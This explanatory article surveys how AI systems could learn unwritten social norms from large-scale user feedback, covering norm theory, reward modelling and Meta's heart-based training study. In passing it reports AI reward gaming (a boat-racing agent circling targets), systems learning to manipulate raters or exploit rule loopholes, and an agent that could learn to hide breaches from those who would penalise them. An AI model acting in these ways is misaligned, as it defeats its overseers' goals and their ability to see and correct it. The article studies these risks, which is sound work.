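# How AI systems can learn unwritten social norms from the feedback of large populations

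## What unwritten norms are and how people signal them

Social norms are a group's shared standards for acceptable behaviour, which members uphold by reacting to one another. Few of them are written down. People learn them largely from small signs of approval and disapproval. AI companies train language models (the programs behind chatbots) on similar signs from large numbers of users, such as a thumbs-down, a rephrased question or an abandoned conversation.

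Suppose an employee joins an office where everyone calls the head of the department Ruth in the kitchen and Dr Keller when a client is in the room. The staff handbook doesn't mention this. In the second week, the new employee says "Ruth" during a client meeting. There is a short pause, and a colleague continues with "As Dr Keller mentioned". Nobody raises the matter afterwards. By the end of the month, the employee uses the right name in each setting, but might struggle to explain who taught them to.

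### Two definitions of a social norm

In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a behavioural rule as a social norm for a type of situation when a sufficiently large part of a population meets two conditions. These people must know that the rule exists and applies to that type of situation. They must also prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people conform only if they also expect sanctions, meaning any response that penalises a breach, from criticism and exclusion to a refusal to answer.

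The coffee queue fits this definition. Everybody would rather go first, but each person waits because the others wait and would mind if someone didn't. If the others stopped queuing, most people would stop too. On Bicchieri's account, a norm can therefore exist even when hardly anyone follows it, as long as enough people would follow it if they expected others to do the same.

Expectations can also be mistaken. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A norm that most people privately dislike can survive this way because each person assumes the others follow it out of conviction. Anyone who collects reactions in such a group learns which norms its members enforce, but possibly little about what they want.

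In *What is Law?* (2011), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, model a community that has no police. Its order depends on a classification of conduct as wrongful or not, and on penalties that ordinary members choose to impose. The order is legal if a court or a council of elders deliberately sets the classification, but it is a spontaneous social order, the kind that norms produce, if the classification grows out of everyday interaction. Their *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) gives withdrawal of cooperation and damage to reputation as typical penalties.

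Their model shows why the group must share a classification. A seller deals with two buyers in each period and can save a cost by delivering badly to one of them. The buyers can respond by staying away for one period. Suppose the price is 10, the cost is 5.50 and the discount factor is 0.9, meaning that the seller values next period's money at 90 per cent of today's. Honest dealing over two periods then earns the seller 17.10. Cheating one buyer earns 18.55 if only the victim stays away, and 14.50 if both buyers do. The seller is therefore deterred only if the bystander stays away too, which requires both buyers to regard the same delivery as wrongful. Economists call the bystander's response third-party punishment, and the colleague who said "As Dr Keller mentioned" was using a very mild form of it.

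Most general definitions blend the two ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, for example, describes group rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. These rules typically appear as common behaviour that sanctions and social pressure maintain. The two accounts classify some cases differently. Bicchieri reserves "social norm" for situations where people's interests conflict, as in a queue, and counts rules of etiquette as conventions, which people follow because they want to match what others do. On that view, the form of address in client meetings is probably a convention. In Hadfield and Weingast's framework, it falls in the same category as queueing if colleagues penalise a breach.

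The wider usage is more practical for a learner who can't see people's expectations but can often see their reactions. However, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, an interdisciplinary paper on robots that follow norms, points out that a community may never have needed sanctions to uphold a particular norm. A learner who waits for a penalty would miss that norm.

People also punish violations of rules that protect nobody. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, and silly if it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Queuing is an important rule, since a person who jumps the queue makes the others wait longer. Saying "Dr Keller" is close to a silly rule, as are many dress codes. Silly rules in this sense can still matter to the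 people who follow them.

The paper's main illustration comes from ethnographers' work with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men smoke every part of an arrow over a grill, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The one man who made his arrows differently, 2.3 metres long and with bright feathers, was mocked and did not socialise with the rest of the village. An AI system told to learn arrow-making might reasonably drop the steps that do nothing for the arrow, but if it considered only efficiency, it would break the village's norms as he did.

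### Preferences, habits, laws and moral principles

A widespread preference can look like a norm from the outside. Most people in an office may take milk in their coffee, yet nobody minds a colleague who drinks it black. Lining up at the coffee machine, however, is a norm, because people demand it of one another. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* draws this contrast and adds a rough behavioural clue, which is that people tend to follow a norm in much the same way but indulge a taste in many different ways.

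A collective habit can be as uniform as a norm. Bicchieri's example is wearing winter coats in Pittsburgh. Everyone there expects others to wear coats in winter, but each person wears one to keep warm and would continue to if the neighbours stopped.

The state explicitly sets out a law, whom it binds and the penalty for breaking it, whereas a social norm usually has no identifiable starting date and carries only informal sanctions. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) gives the example of employment, where a contract formally regulates the relationship but reputation, gossip and blacklisting usually influence behavior at work more.

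Moral principles are harder to separate from social norms, and Bicchieri accepts that the boundary is debatable. One test is which excuses are acceptable. "Nobody else was waiting" is a reasonable defence for walking straight up to the coffee machine, but "everybody else was doing it" doesn't excuse cruelty to a colleague, because people hold to a moral principle regardless of what others do.

### What makes a norm tacit

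A tacit norm is one that members of a group follow and enforce without having stated it, and often without being able to state it fully. Ruth's colleagues could probably state the rule about clients if somebody asked. They would find it harder to list every case in advance, such as a former client, a supplier, or a client's teenage daughter on a visit, but each of them would know what to say if one came up.

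DARPA's *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (2017), an announcement from the US military's research agency, described norms as intuitively obvious to most people, enormous in number and highly specific to context. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* reports early results from asking people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path. Of the norms they gave, 95 per cent were specific to the scene. Among the eight norms stated most often, agreement ranged from 94 per cent for the first to 21 per cent for the eighth. A low figure may mean that people disagree about a norm, or only that it did not come to mind.

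The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that we can know more than we can tell and thought that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". The *Introduction* (2014) to a book on the subject pairs this last remark with a later version from the sociologist Harry Collins, who holds that strings of symbols have no meaning until someone interprets them. For example, someone who reads "use titles in front of clients" in a handbook would still need to know who counts as a client and when a meeting has turned into a chat.

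Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort, such as where the spare cups are. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a living language. Collins's strongest claim is that a person can acquire collective tacit knowledge only through socialisation, meaning by living among the people who have it. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, explains this claim through Collins's comparison of the links between people's brains in a society to the links between neurones in a single brain, and his description of individuals as parasites that feed on the knowledge the society holds.

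If Collins is right, the newcomer learned about "Dr Keller" by joining the office and could not have learned the same thing from a description of it. The consequences for machines are less clear. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) grants that language models have improved startlingly and could keep up with changing knowledge by learning from the internet, but he finds that they have no moral compass and state fabrications as fluently as facts.

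*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how gravitational-wave physicists chose to ignore a fringe paper, largely because of tacit knowledge they had built up in conversation within closed groups. It argues that language models "cannot or do not currently" have access to such conversations. The difference between "cannot" and "do not" matters because recordings and daily contact with users might reduce the obstacle if it is access, but more data would not help if the obstacle is that a machine does not belong to any society.

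The philosopher Stephen Turner rejects Collins's premise that groups hold knowledge collectively. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins confuses the collective with the social, because the evidence shows people interacting but does not show that a group knows anything beyond what passes between its members. On Turner's view, a learner needs nothing beyond these interactions, which makes it more plausible that a system could learn norms from them alone. It remains an open question whether a system that receives reactions from millions of people takes part in a society in Collins's sense or only holds records of one.

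### The forms that feedback takes

A teacher is anyone whose reactions help train a system, whether or not they know it. Some teachers give explicit judgments, while others give only implicit feedback, which is behaviour that developers interpret as evidence of approval or disapproval. The main forms of feedback differ considerably in what a system can learn from them.

| Form | Example | What a learner can infer | What stays open |
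|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A user gives an answer a thumbs-down | The user disapproved; a graded scale also indicates how strongly | Which feature of the answer was at fault |
| Comparison | A person sees two draft emails and picks the one with "Dr Keller" | Which draft that person thinks better | Whether either draft is acceptable |
| Correction | "We say Dr Keller in front of clients" | The breach, the remedy and part of the context | How far the rule extends |
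| Follow-up | A user writes "make it more formal" | The first attempt fell short, and in which direction | Whether the user is applying a norm or a personal taste |
| Exclusion | Colleagues stop inviting the newcomer to client meetings | Something mattered enough for people to withdraw cooperation | Which of many acts caused it |
| Silence | The room pauses, or a user leaves without replying | Very little without other evidence | Whether the person was offended, satisfied or busy |

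Corrections are the most informative of these signals and probably among the least common. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) notes that people typically sanction each other through low-information signals such as silence, avoidance and exclusion, and that online communities often remove or ignore a post without explaining why. A learner therefore needs what the paper calls normative competence, which in practice means detecting a sanction, attributing it to the behaviour that caused it, and adjusting.

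People signal approval even more rarely. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* observes that nobody gets praise for standing in line, because people praise conduct that exceeds a norm and take compliance for granted. Disapproval is more useful, and its strength gives some indication of how seriously people take the norm. But people show it only when somebody breaks a norm, so a community that mostly follows its norms produces few examples to learn from.

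Watching what people do only partly fills this gap, because when everyone obeys a prohibition, there are no violations to observe. Bicchieri mentions the rule against staring at passers-by, which foreigners have to learn by trial and error. The newcomer could have heard people say "Dr Keller" in a dozen client meetings without learning that "Ruth" was wrong rather than just less common.

### Diffuse, inconsistent and unverified feedback

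Reactions from a large population (population-level feedback, as opposed to the judgments of a few trained annotators) can be defective in three separate ways.

Feedback is diffuse when it consists of many weak reactions, spread over many people and occasions, few of which explain what was wrong. In an office, one person pauses at something a newcomer says, another looks down at the table a week later, and a third quietly rewrites the newcomer's email before it goes out. No single reaction would teach the newcomer much. Similarly, a few thousand chatbot users might each leave a conversation slightly sooner when the chatbot drafts a letter that is too familiar in tone.

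Feedback is inconsistent when the same behaviour draws approval on one occasion and disapproval on another. The sales team may find "Dr Keller" stiff and tease the newcomer for it, while the legal team frowns at "Ruth". Both reactions can be clear and sincere. The inconsistency may come from two groups with different norms, from a norm that is changing, or from one person's bad mood. A record of only the words and the reaction does not show which cause applies. Researchers call the missing facts, such as the community or situation of the person giving feedback, hidden context.

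Feedback is unverified when nobody has checked that the teacher knows the norm, means the reaction, and is reacting to the behaviour in question. Suppose a colleague tells the newcomer, with a straight face, that the head of the department likes to be called "Madam Director". The instruction is false, but it is specific, and two friends who are in on the joke may confirm it, so it is neither diffuse nor inconsistent. Honest teachers can also mislead, such as a temporary worker who has guessed at the custom or a user who presses the wrong button by accident.

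### Training a language model on human judgments

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. It also learns a good deal about norms, since people write at length about manners and offences. Developers then collect human judgments, often by showing a person two responses to the same request and asking which is better. They use these judgments to train a separate reward model, which gives each response a score, r, that predicts how people would rate it.

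A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, commonly connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on how far A's score is above or below B's. The probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, about 73 per cent if A leads by one point, and about 88 per cent if A leads by two. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If four people in five prefer the email with "Dr Keller" to the same email with "Ruth", the first email's fitted score should be about 1.4 points higher.

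Adding ten points to both scores would leave every probability unchanged. The scores therefore rank responses but, unlike a norm, don't mark where acceptable behaviour ends. The basic formula also has no term for who made the judgment or in what setting, so the sales team's and the legal team's choices feed into the same r unless a developer adds that information. Wynn and colleagues similarly object that current training methods align a system to individuals, or to aggregates of individuals, and miss group dynamics.

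In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. For a single response, they try to raise r − β log(p_new / p_start), where r is the reward model's score, p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the new and starting models assign to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is trained on judgments of a limited range of text, and its scores become unreliable outside that range. If the "Dr Keller" emails did well in the comparisons and the penalty is too weak, the assistant may end up putting her title in every sentence.

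## Why teach norms through many people's reactions instead of written rules

The office could settle the matter of Dr Keller by adding a line to the staff handbook, such as "use titles in front of clients". A developer could likewise write the rule into a chatbot's instructions, without collecting anyone's reactions. The case for learning norms from reactions has four steps:

1. No set of instructions covers every situation.
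2. People fill the gaps with norms they share.
3. Those norms are too numerous, too local and too changeable for anyone to write down in full.
4. A system that needs them must therefore learn them from the people who uphold them.

The first three steps have strong support, but the last is weaker because a system could also learn a norm from sources other than people's reactions.

### Instructions are always incomplete

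*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the economics of contracts. A complete contract would specify what someone earns for every action in every possible situation, but real contracts fall far short of this. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

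Some gaps in a contract arise because nobody thought of the situation, and others because drafting another clause would cost more than it is worth. A contract may also omit something very important because no court could check it. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

Most of these reasons also apply to reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's actions. OpenAI, for example, rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game and found that it could score well by circling the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such mismatches between the reward and the intended goal are routine and largely unavoidable.

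Adding rules can make results worse. A school that pays teachers by test results encourages them to drill students for tests instead of teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a large reward for using titles correctly might produce an assistant that never gets "Dr Keller" wrong but writes cold, stilted emails.

### How people fill the gaps

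Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room for a dollar a box. The contract doesn't mention vases because the room has none. One day a vase appears on the worker's usual route, and the worker walks around it. A robot that learned the route in an empty room and is rewarded only for carrying boxes would knock the vase over.

According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the worker treats the contract as if it contained an unwritten term about breakages. If the worker broke the vase, the employer might deduct its cost or dismiss the worker, other employers might hear about it, and the worker would probably feel ashamed. The same background knowledge protects the worker from unreasonable demands, such as finishing the job after the employer has locked the door.

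Some illustrative figures show how this works. If the detour costs the worker $2 in lost boxes, and breaking the vase would cost $50 in damages and lost work if people judged it wrong, the detour is worthwhile whenever the chance of that judgment is above 4 per cent. A machine could make a similar calculation:

total reward = written reward − λ × P(the community would judge the action wrongful in this context)

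Here λ is the size of the penalty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this idea in words and compare it to guilt and shame, through which people apply social penalties to themselves. Designers can choose λ, but the probability P depends on the community and the circumstances, so the system has to predict it each time.

### Why nobody can write all the norms down

Norms are hard to write down as a list of rules because the right action depends on the circumstances and on what the community believes. Take the rule "don't break vases" for a robot carrying boxes. The boxes may contain medical equipment that injured patients need urgently, so nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call building a particular community's norms into a system "as impossible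 a task as writing a complete contract".

Even a short, familiar rule has exceptions that its wording leaves out. Arnold and Scheutz, who study norms for robots, point out that drivers should wait at a red light unless the light is stuck on red or a police officer waves them through.

Models that follow a rule too literally can produce absurd results. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) described an image generator that developers had taught not to depict only white men, and which applied this rule to pictures of German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would have kept to the historical facts or asked what the picture was for. Hadfield also cited mask-wearing during the Covid-19 pandemic as a norm that changed quickly and for many reasons. Written rules about masks could have been out of date within a month.

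### From shared norms to people's reactions

When nobody can write a norm down, a system can still learn it from the reactions of the people who enforce it. It helps to involve many people, because a few trained annotators will know the customs of only a few communities. But reactions are not the only evidence. People also learn norms from conversation, news reports and the rulings of courts and managers, and a language model's pretraining data includes a great deal of writing about manners.

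The usual forms of feedback also don't fully fit this argument. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that norms emerge from how members of a group deal with one another, but a rating records one person's preference. If an AI drafts an email that begins "Dear Ruth", for example, the employee who asked for the draft may give it a thumbs-down, but the client who would have found the greeting too familiar doesn't rate it.

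When an audience member asked whether training on human feedback could extract norms from people's heads, Hadfield agreed that each person carries a model of the group's norms. But a developer can't store this model once and rely on it, because the norms keep changing. On this view, ratings are useful evidence, but a system also needs a way to observe the community after training.

### Learning what not to do

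The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes a more modest case for norms. He divides the problem of learning values into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He argues that ordinary AI research will keep making progress on what to do, and that catastrophes happen when a capable system doesn't know what to avoid. Many norms supply this knowledge. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things long before they can explain what a good life is.

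Shah thinks norms are probably easier to learn than values. People struggle to define their own values, but they generally do well at picking up a society's norms, which shows that norms can be learned. Researchers can also check a system's progress more easily, because they can name plenty of norms to test it on. Some evidence of norms doesn't require a reaction. For example, a system could infer from a clean carpet that people shouldn't walk on it in muddy shoes.

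Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that any robust solution to AI alignment will need norms. Shah suggests that following norms may be enough to avoid catastrophe, though not to give people everything they want from AI. People would stay in charge and use AI systems as tools while they worked out their longer-term goals. Shah claims that this approach is easier than learning the full range of human values, but leaves open whether other approaches to safety are easier still.

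A system can break a norm by doing nothing. Some norms require action, such as helping an injured person in the street, and a robot that stands still in a doorway is blocking the way. A system that learned only prohibitions would miss the first case and might miss the second.

### When any reaction may be wrong

Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* starts from the possibility that any piece of feedback is mistaken. Norms result from complex negotiation between people, so Demski doubts that they maximise some fixed set of values. Demski mainly compares learning norms to learning a language. Children learn to tell correct usage from mistakes, even though the speech they hear is full of slips and half-finished sentences and nobody can give them a full list of grammatical rules. They have no gold standard, meaning no source they can always treat as right.

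One partial remedy is to give each reaction less than full weight. Demski also wants the system to be able to revise its view of what a reaction meant, which it could not do with a fixed rule for interpreting reactions. Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that saying "Ruth" in front of clients is wrong. A colleague then pauses, and the newcomer believes such pauses are three times as likely after a breach as otherwise, so the chance rises to 75 per cent. If the newcomer later discovers that this colleague pauses just as often whatever anyone says, the pause was not evidence and the chance returns to 50 per cent.

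The rule for revising interpretations may be wrong too, and so may the rule for revising that rule. Demski therefore wants systems to learn at every level and apply lessons from one level to the others. People should also be able to criticise how a system reached an answer, since it might give the right answer for a bad reason, such as having learned to manipulate the person who rates it.

Demski's first design uses quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of fairly safe options instead of always taking the top-scoring one. This limits the damage if the scores are wrong. However, Demski acknowledges that the design can't reinterpret feedback, because its effect is permanent once someone has translated it into an update. Shah questions whether people can give useful feedback at such abstract levels, where they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case.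 The diagnosis is therefore more convincing than the design, and a practical system might need only a good enough way to interpret feedback.

### Fixed constitutions and pooled preferences

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell apply the argument to AI agents that run businesses or advise governments. They criticise two common approaches, which are to train a model on a constitution (a written set of principles) or to collect and combine many people's preferences. They argue that people continually remake norms by deciding what to tolerate, what to criticise and whom to deal with, whereas both approaches treat norms as fixed content that developers can gather in advance.

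The essay also extends the argument about incomplete contracts to the norms and laws that fill their gaps. These have gaps of their own, because a rule has to be general to guide a whole community. Societies therefore need courts, councils of elders or similar bodies to settle doubtful cases.

For example, an AI agent might choose suppliers for a large retailer. A local official urges it to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. Another supplier's salesperson sends emails that disparage a racial group or a political party. One community might expect the retailer to refuse to deal with that second supplier, while another might think a salesperson's opinions should not affect purchasing decisions. The agent could not learn which community it was working in from an average of their preferences.

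Under one proposal, agents would predict, when they act, how the relevant community would judge an action and whether anyone would penalise it. The proposal also includes new public bodies, made up of citizens' assemblies, juries or expert panels, which would write standards, publish example judgments and answer agents' questions in doubtful cases. A retailers' association could set one up to keep its members' agents from giving in to political pressure.

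The proposal gives written documents a large role. It argues that a collection of user ratings is inadequate for much the same reason as a document that nobody interprets or updates. This argument supports learning from a community, but it gives little support to a developer who only counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Outdated norms and loopholes

Norms that work for people may fail when technology changes what is possible. A community may let its members say whatever they like and encourage them to be interesting. This is harmless as long as nobody can be more than fairly interesting. A system that wrote text people couldn't stop reading would follow the norm and still do serious harm. Shah accepts that powerful AI might require norms to change rapidly. Continued learning only partly solves this, since a system can't learn a new norm until people have noticed the problem and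 begun to react to it.

A capable system might also follow a norm literally while defeating its purpose. In Arnold and Scheutz's example, a passenger offers an elderly person a seat but doesn't get up. Researchers worry that a system with a strong goal will look for the nearest strategy that its rules don't block. Shah thinks this is very likely if the norms are fixed, but less worrying if they change as fast as the world does.

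Predicting how the community would judge an action closes some loopholes, because people would object to the passenger as soon as they saw what was happening. It does not address breaches that nobody sees. The Knight essay therefore distinguishes normative competence, which is skill at avoiding penalties, from compliance, which is keeping to the community's standards even when a breach would probably go unpunished. An agent with only competence might learn to hide what it does.

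### Unjust norms and moral guard rails

A system that learns faithfully from a community will also learn its prejudices. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users it talked to. Within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and tweeted that it loved feminism, and Microsoft took it down the same day.

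Olson argues that a system like Tay can be right about morality only by luck. If its users had been kind, it would have produced kinder statements, but it would have had no better reason for them. Olson therefore wants such systems to have a few basic principles, such as the worth of human beings, as moral guard rails that don't depend on the training data. The system would treat a hateful post as evidence of what some people believe, and check that view against these principles before adopting it.

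An AI system could still learn conventions, such as whether to wear a suit to a meeting or address someone as "Dr Keller", which can be learned only from other people's behaviour.

Olson proposes testing whether a system can tell conventions from rules against harm, using a questionnaire adapted from one that psychologists use with children. Researchers would train the system on ordinary judgments and ask it which actions are acceptable. They would then train it on reversed judgments, such as "you should hit others with a bat", and false exceptions, such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop, and repeat the questions. The system should change its answers about conventions but not its answers about harm. Olson reports no results from this test. In Olson's view, carefully chosen early training would not be enough if later examples could override it.

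The developers who choose the principles could be seen as just another authority. Olson takes this objection seriously, and replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook. But an abstract principle like "Do not harm people" doesn't settle whether teasing a newcomer is harmful, and Olson accepts that a system would need a lot of experience to learn what counts as harm. Users who couldn't change the principle might still mislead the system about when it applies.

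### Written rules compared with learned norms

Written rules have an advantage that the argument from incompleteness doesn't remove, which is that people can read them and object to them.

| | Written rules | Norms learned from reactions |
|---|---|---|
| New situations | Someone has to interpret the text | The system generalises from earlier cases, perhaps wrongly |
| Local differences | The authors have to know and list them | The system can learn them if its data identifies the community |
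| Change | An amendment can take effect on a set date | The system needs new training or current information about reactions |
| Inspection | Anyone with access can read the rule | Observers have to infer the norm from the system's behaviour |
| Challenge | A critic can dispute the wording | A critic first has to show that a pattern exists |

A written rule is easier to challenge than one a chatbot has learned from a million small reactions. A newcomer who thinks a handbook's rule about titles is pompous can point to it and ask for a change. The learned rule isn't written down, and perhaps nobody knows it exists.

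The difference between teaching through written rules and teaching through people's reactions is smaller in practice, because a language model also has to learn how to apply a written principle, and people who read the principle can't see what the model has learned. Hadfield argues that a constitution makes little sense without institutions to settle what phrases such as "due process" mean. Published standards and example judgments would give critics something definite to challenge, but critics would still have to test the system to find out whether it followed them.

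## How scattered reactions become a training signal

Before a system can learn from people's reactions, someone has to choose which reactions to use and turn them into numbers. An early example is Cobot, a program in the online chat community LambdaMOO that learned from users who rewarded or punished its actions. Isbell and Shelton (2001) report that 254 users left 3,171 rewards and punishments over five months, or about 12 each. From these, Cobot learned the preferences of a number of users and adjusted its behaviour to its current state. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how it also learned the proper way to respond to individual users by watching how people there treated one another.

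Twelve reactions per person is a lot for a commercial chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta's AI chatbot put a heart on only about one message in a thousand. At that rate, a person would receive about 12,000 messages before leaving 12 hearts.

### Choosing a reaction and predicting it

Han and colleagues at Meta wanted to train a language model on the reactions of ordinary users. Paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, so their priorities may differ from those of the chatbot's users.

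The team looked for a reaction that was frequent enough, clearly positive or negative, and linked to lasting satisfaction, and chose the heart. Users who marked a 10 percentage point higher share of messages with a heart on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in the share of messages marked with a thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and with a thumbs-down, 7 per cent lower odds.

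This choice limits what the system can learn about norms. People rarely praise a response just for following a norm, so a heart probably marks one that pleased somebody more than usual.

The team then built a training set of one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's response and a label, which was 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not. Users who left no heart may have disliked the response, been indifferent to it or not known about the button.

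Only 0.1 per cent of messages had hearts, so a random sample of a million would have contained about 1,000 messages with hearts. The team therefore raised the share to 10 per cent, or 100,000 examples, and trained a small language model to estimate the probability p that a response would receive a heart. The training penalty is −log p for a response with a heart and −log(1 − p) for one without. If the model estimates a 90 per cent chance of a heart and the response doesn't receive one, the penalty is about 2.3. With an estimate of 10 per cent, it would be about 0.1.

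The extra hearts inflate the estimates. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of all users would leave a heart, and the correction is easiest to work out in odds:

true odds = odds from the score × (natural odds of a heart / odds in the training set)

A score of 0.5 means odds of 1. To correct for the training set, multiply these odds by the natural odds (0.001/0.999) and divide by the odds in the training set (0.1/0.9). The true odds are then about 0.009, so a response with that score would get a heart about 0.9 per cent of the time, nine times the average rate. The correction leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

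Unlike a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula, this model scores one response at a time. Chatbot users normally see a single response, so there is nothing to compare it with. To test how much the missing comparison matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, randomly removed one response from each pair, and trained a model on the rest. It was only 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred response than a model trained on full pairs. However, someone had deliberately judged every example in that test, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when users give no feedback.

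On new conversations, the heart model would score a response with a heart above one without about 85 per cent of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also correlated strongly (0.95) with the changes in hearts that those versions received in live tests. But it was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

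### What the hearts changed

The team next used the heart model in reinforcement learning, alongside two reward models trained on annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The language model generated four responses to each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest, with the usual penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

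Finally, the team randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

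The 28 per cent rise is much larger than chance would produce. The smaller rise is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 per cent to about 19 per cent. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, but one user can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot also said goodbye more often, in phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

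A system can learn a polite phrase without learning the norm that governs it. People say goodbye when a conversation is over. Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight on hearts learned that farewells tended to get hearts, but it said goodbye at the wrong times. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again each time the user typed more.

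The heart model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering these cases from the training data made little difference, so the team relied on the safety reward model to counteract the bias. Although Han and colleagues consider helpfulness and safety largely maintained, their table shows that the version that gained 28 per cent more hearts lost 16 per cent of its helpfulness score.

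### How rarely a particular norm gets a reaction

Hearts influenced the chatbot's general tone because tone is present in every message. Most norms apply much less often. Suppose the norm about using titles with clients matters in one message in 10,000, and 0.1 per cent of those messages draw a reaction. Ten million messages would then include 1,000 in which the norm matters, and one of those would draw a reaction. A developer who wanted 1,000 reactions would need 10 billion messages, and many of those reactions would concern something else in the email.

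The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a language model doesn't have to learn every norm separately. Reactions to emails that address judges, professors or doctors too casually could help it learn how to address Dr Keller. But this generalisation works best for norms that resemble many others, so it may help less with a custom peculiar to one office.

The people who react are also not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 people receive a draft that uses a first name, and 200 of them object to it. If one in 50 objectors presses thumbs-down and one in 400 of the others presses thumbs-up, the developer receives four complaints and two approvals. Two thirds of the reactions are negative, although 80 per cent of the people had no objection. If the objectors had all left without reacting, the developer would have received only the two approvals.

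For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users about what they do when a response disappoints them. Many repeated or rephrased the request. Others started a new conversation, tried another chatbot, or accepted a poor answer and corrected it themselves. One said, "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting."

The study groups the reasons for poor feedback into four barriers:

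- **Common ground:** the chatbot loses track of the task, and the user gives up on steering it back.
- **Verifiability:** the user can't easily check whether the answer is right, and so skips the check.
- **Communication:** the user senses that something is wrong but can't put it into words.
- **Informativeness:** the user says too little for the chatbot to know what to change.

The communication barrier matters especially for tacit norms. An employee may feel that an email is "off" without being able to say that it's too familiar for a client.

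Experience also affects who gives feedback. Five of the 16 interviewees had little experience of using chatbots for complex tasks, and some of them didn't know they could give feedback. A developer who relies on volunteered reactions will therefore probably hear more from experienced users, whose norms may not be typical.

Better design can get users to give more feedback. Sharma and colleagues built an interface that let users highlight a passage and comment on it, with a chatbot that asked questions about vague complaints. In a trial, 20 people doing writing tasks gave more frequent and better feedback than they did with ChatGPT. However, they had agreed to spend at least 20 minutes on each task, which is longer than most users would spend on a single email.

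### Learning from what users type next

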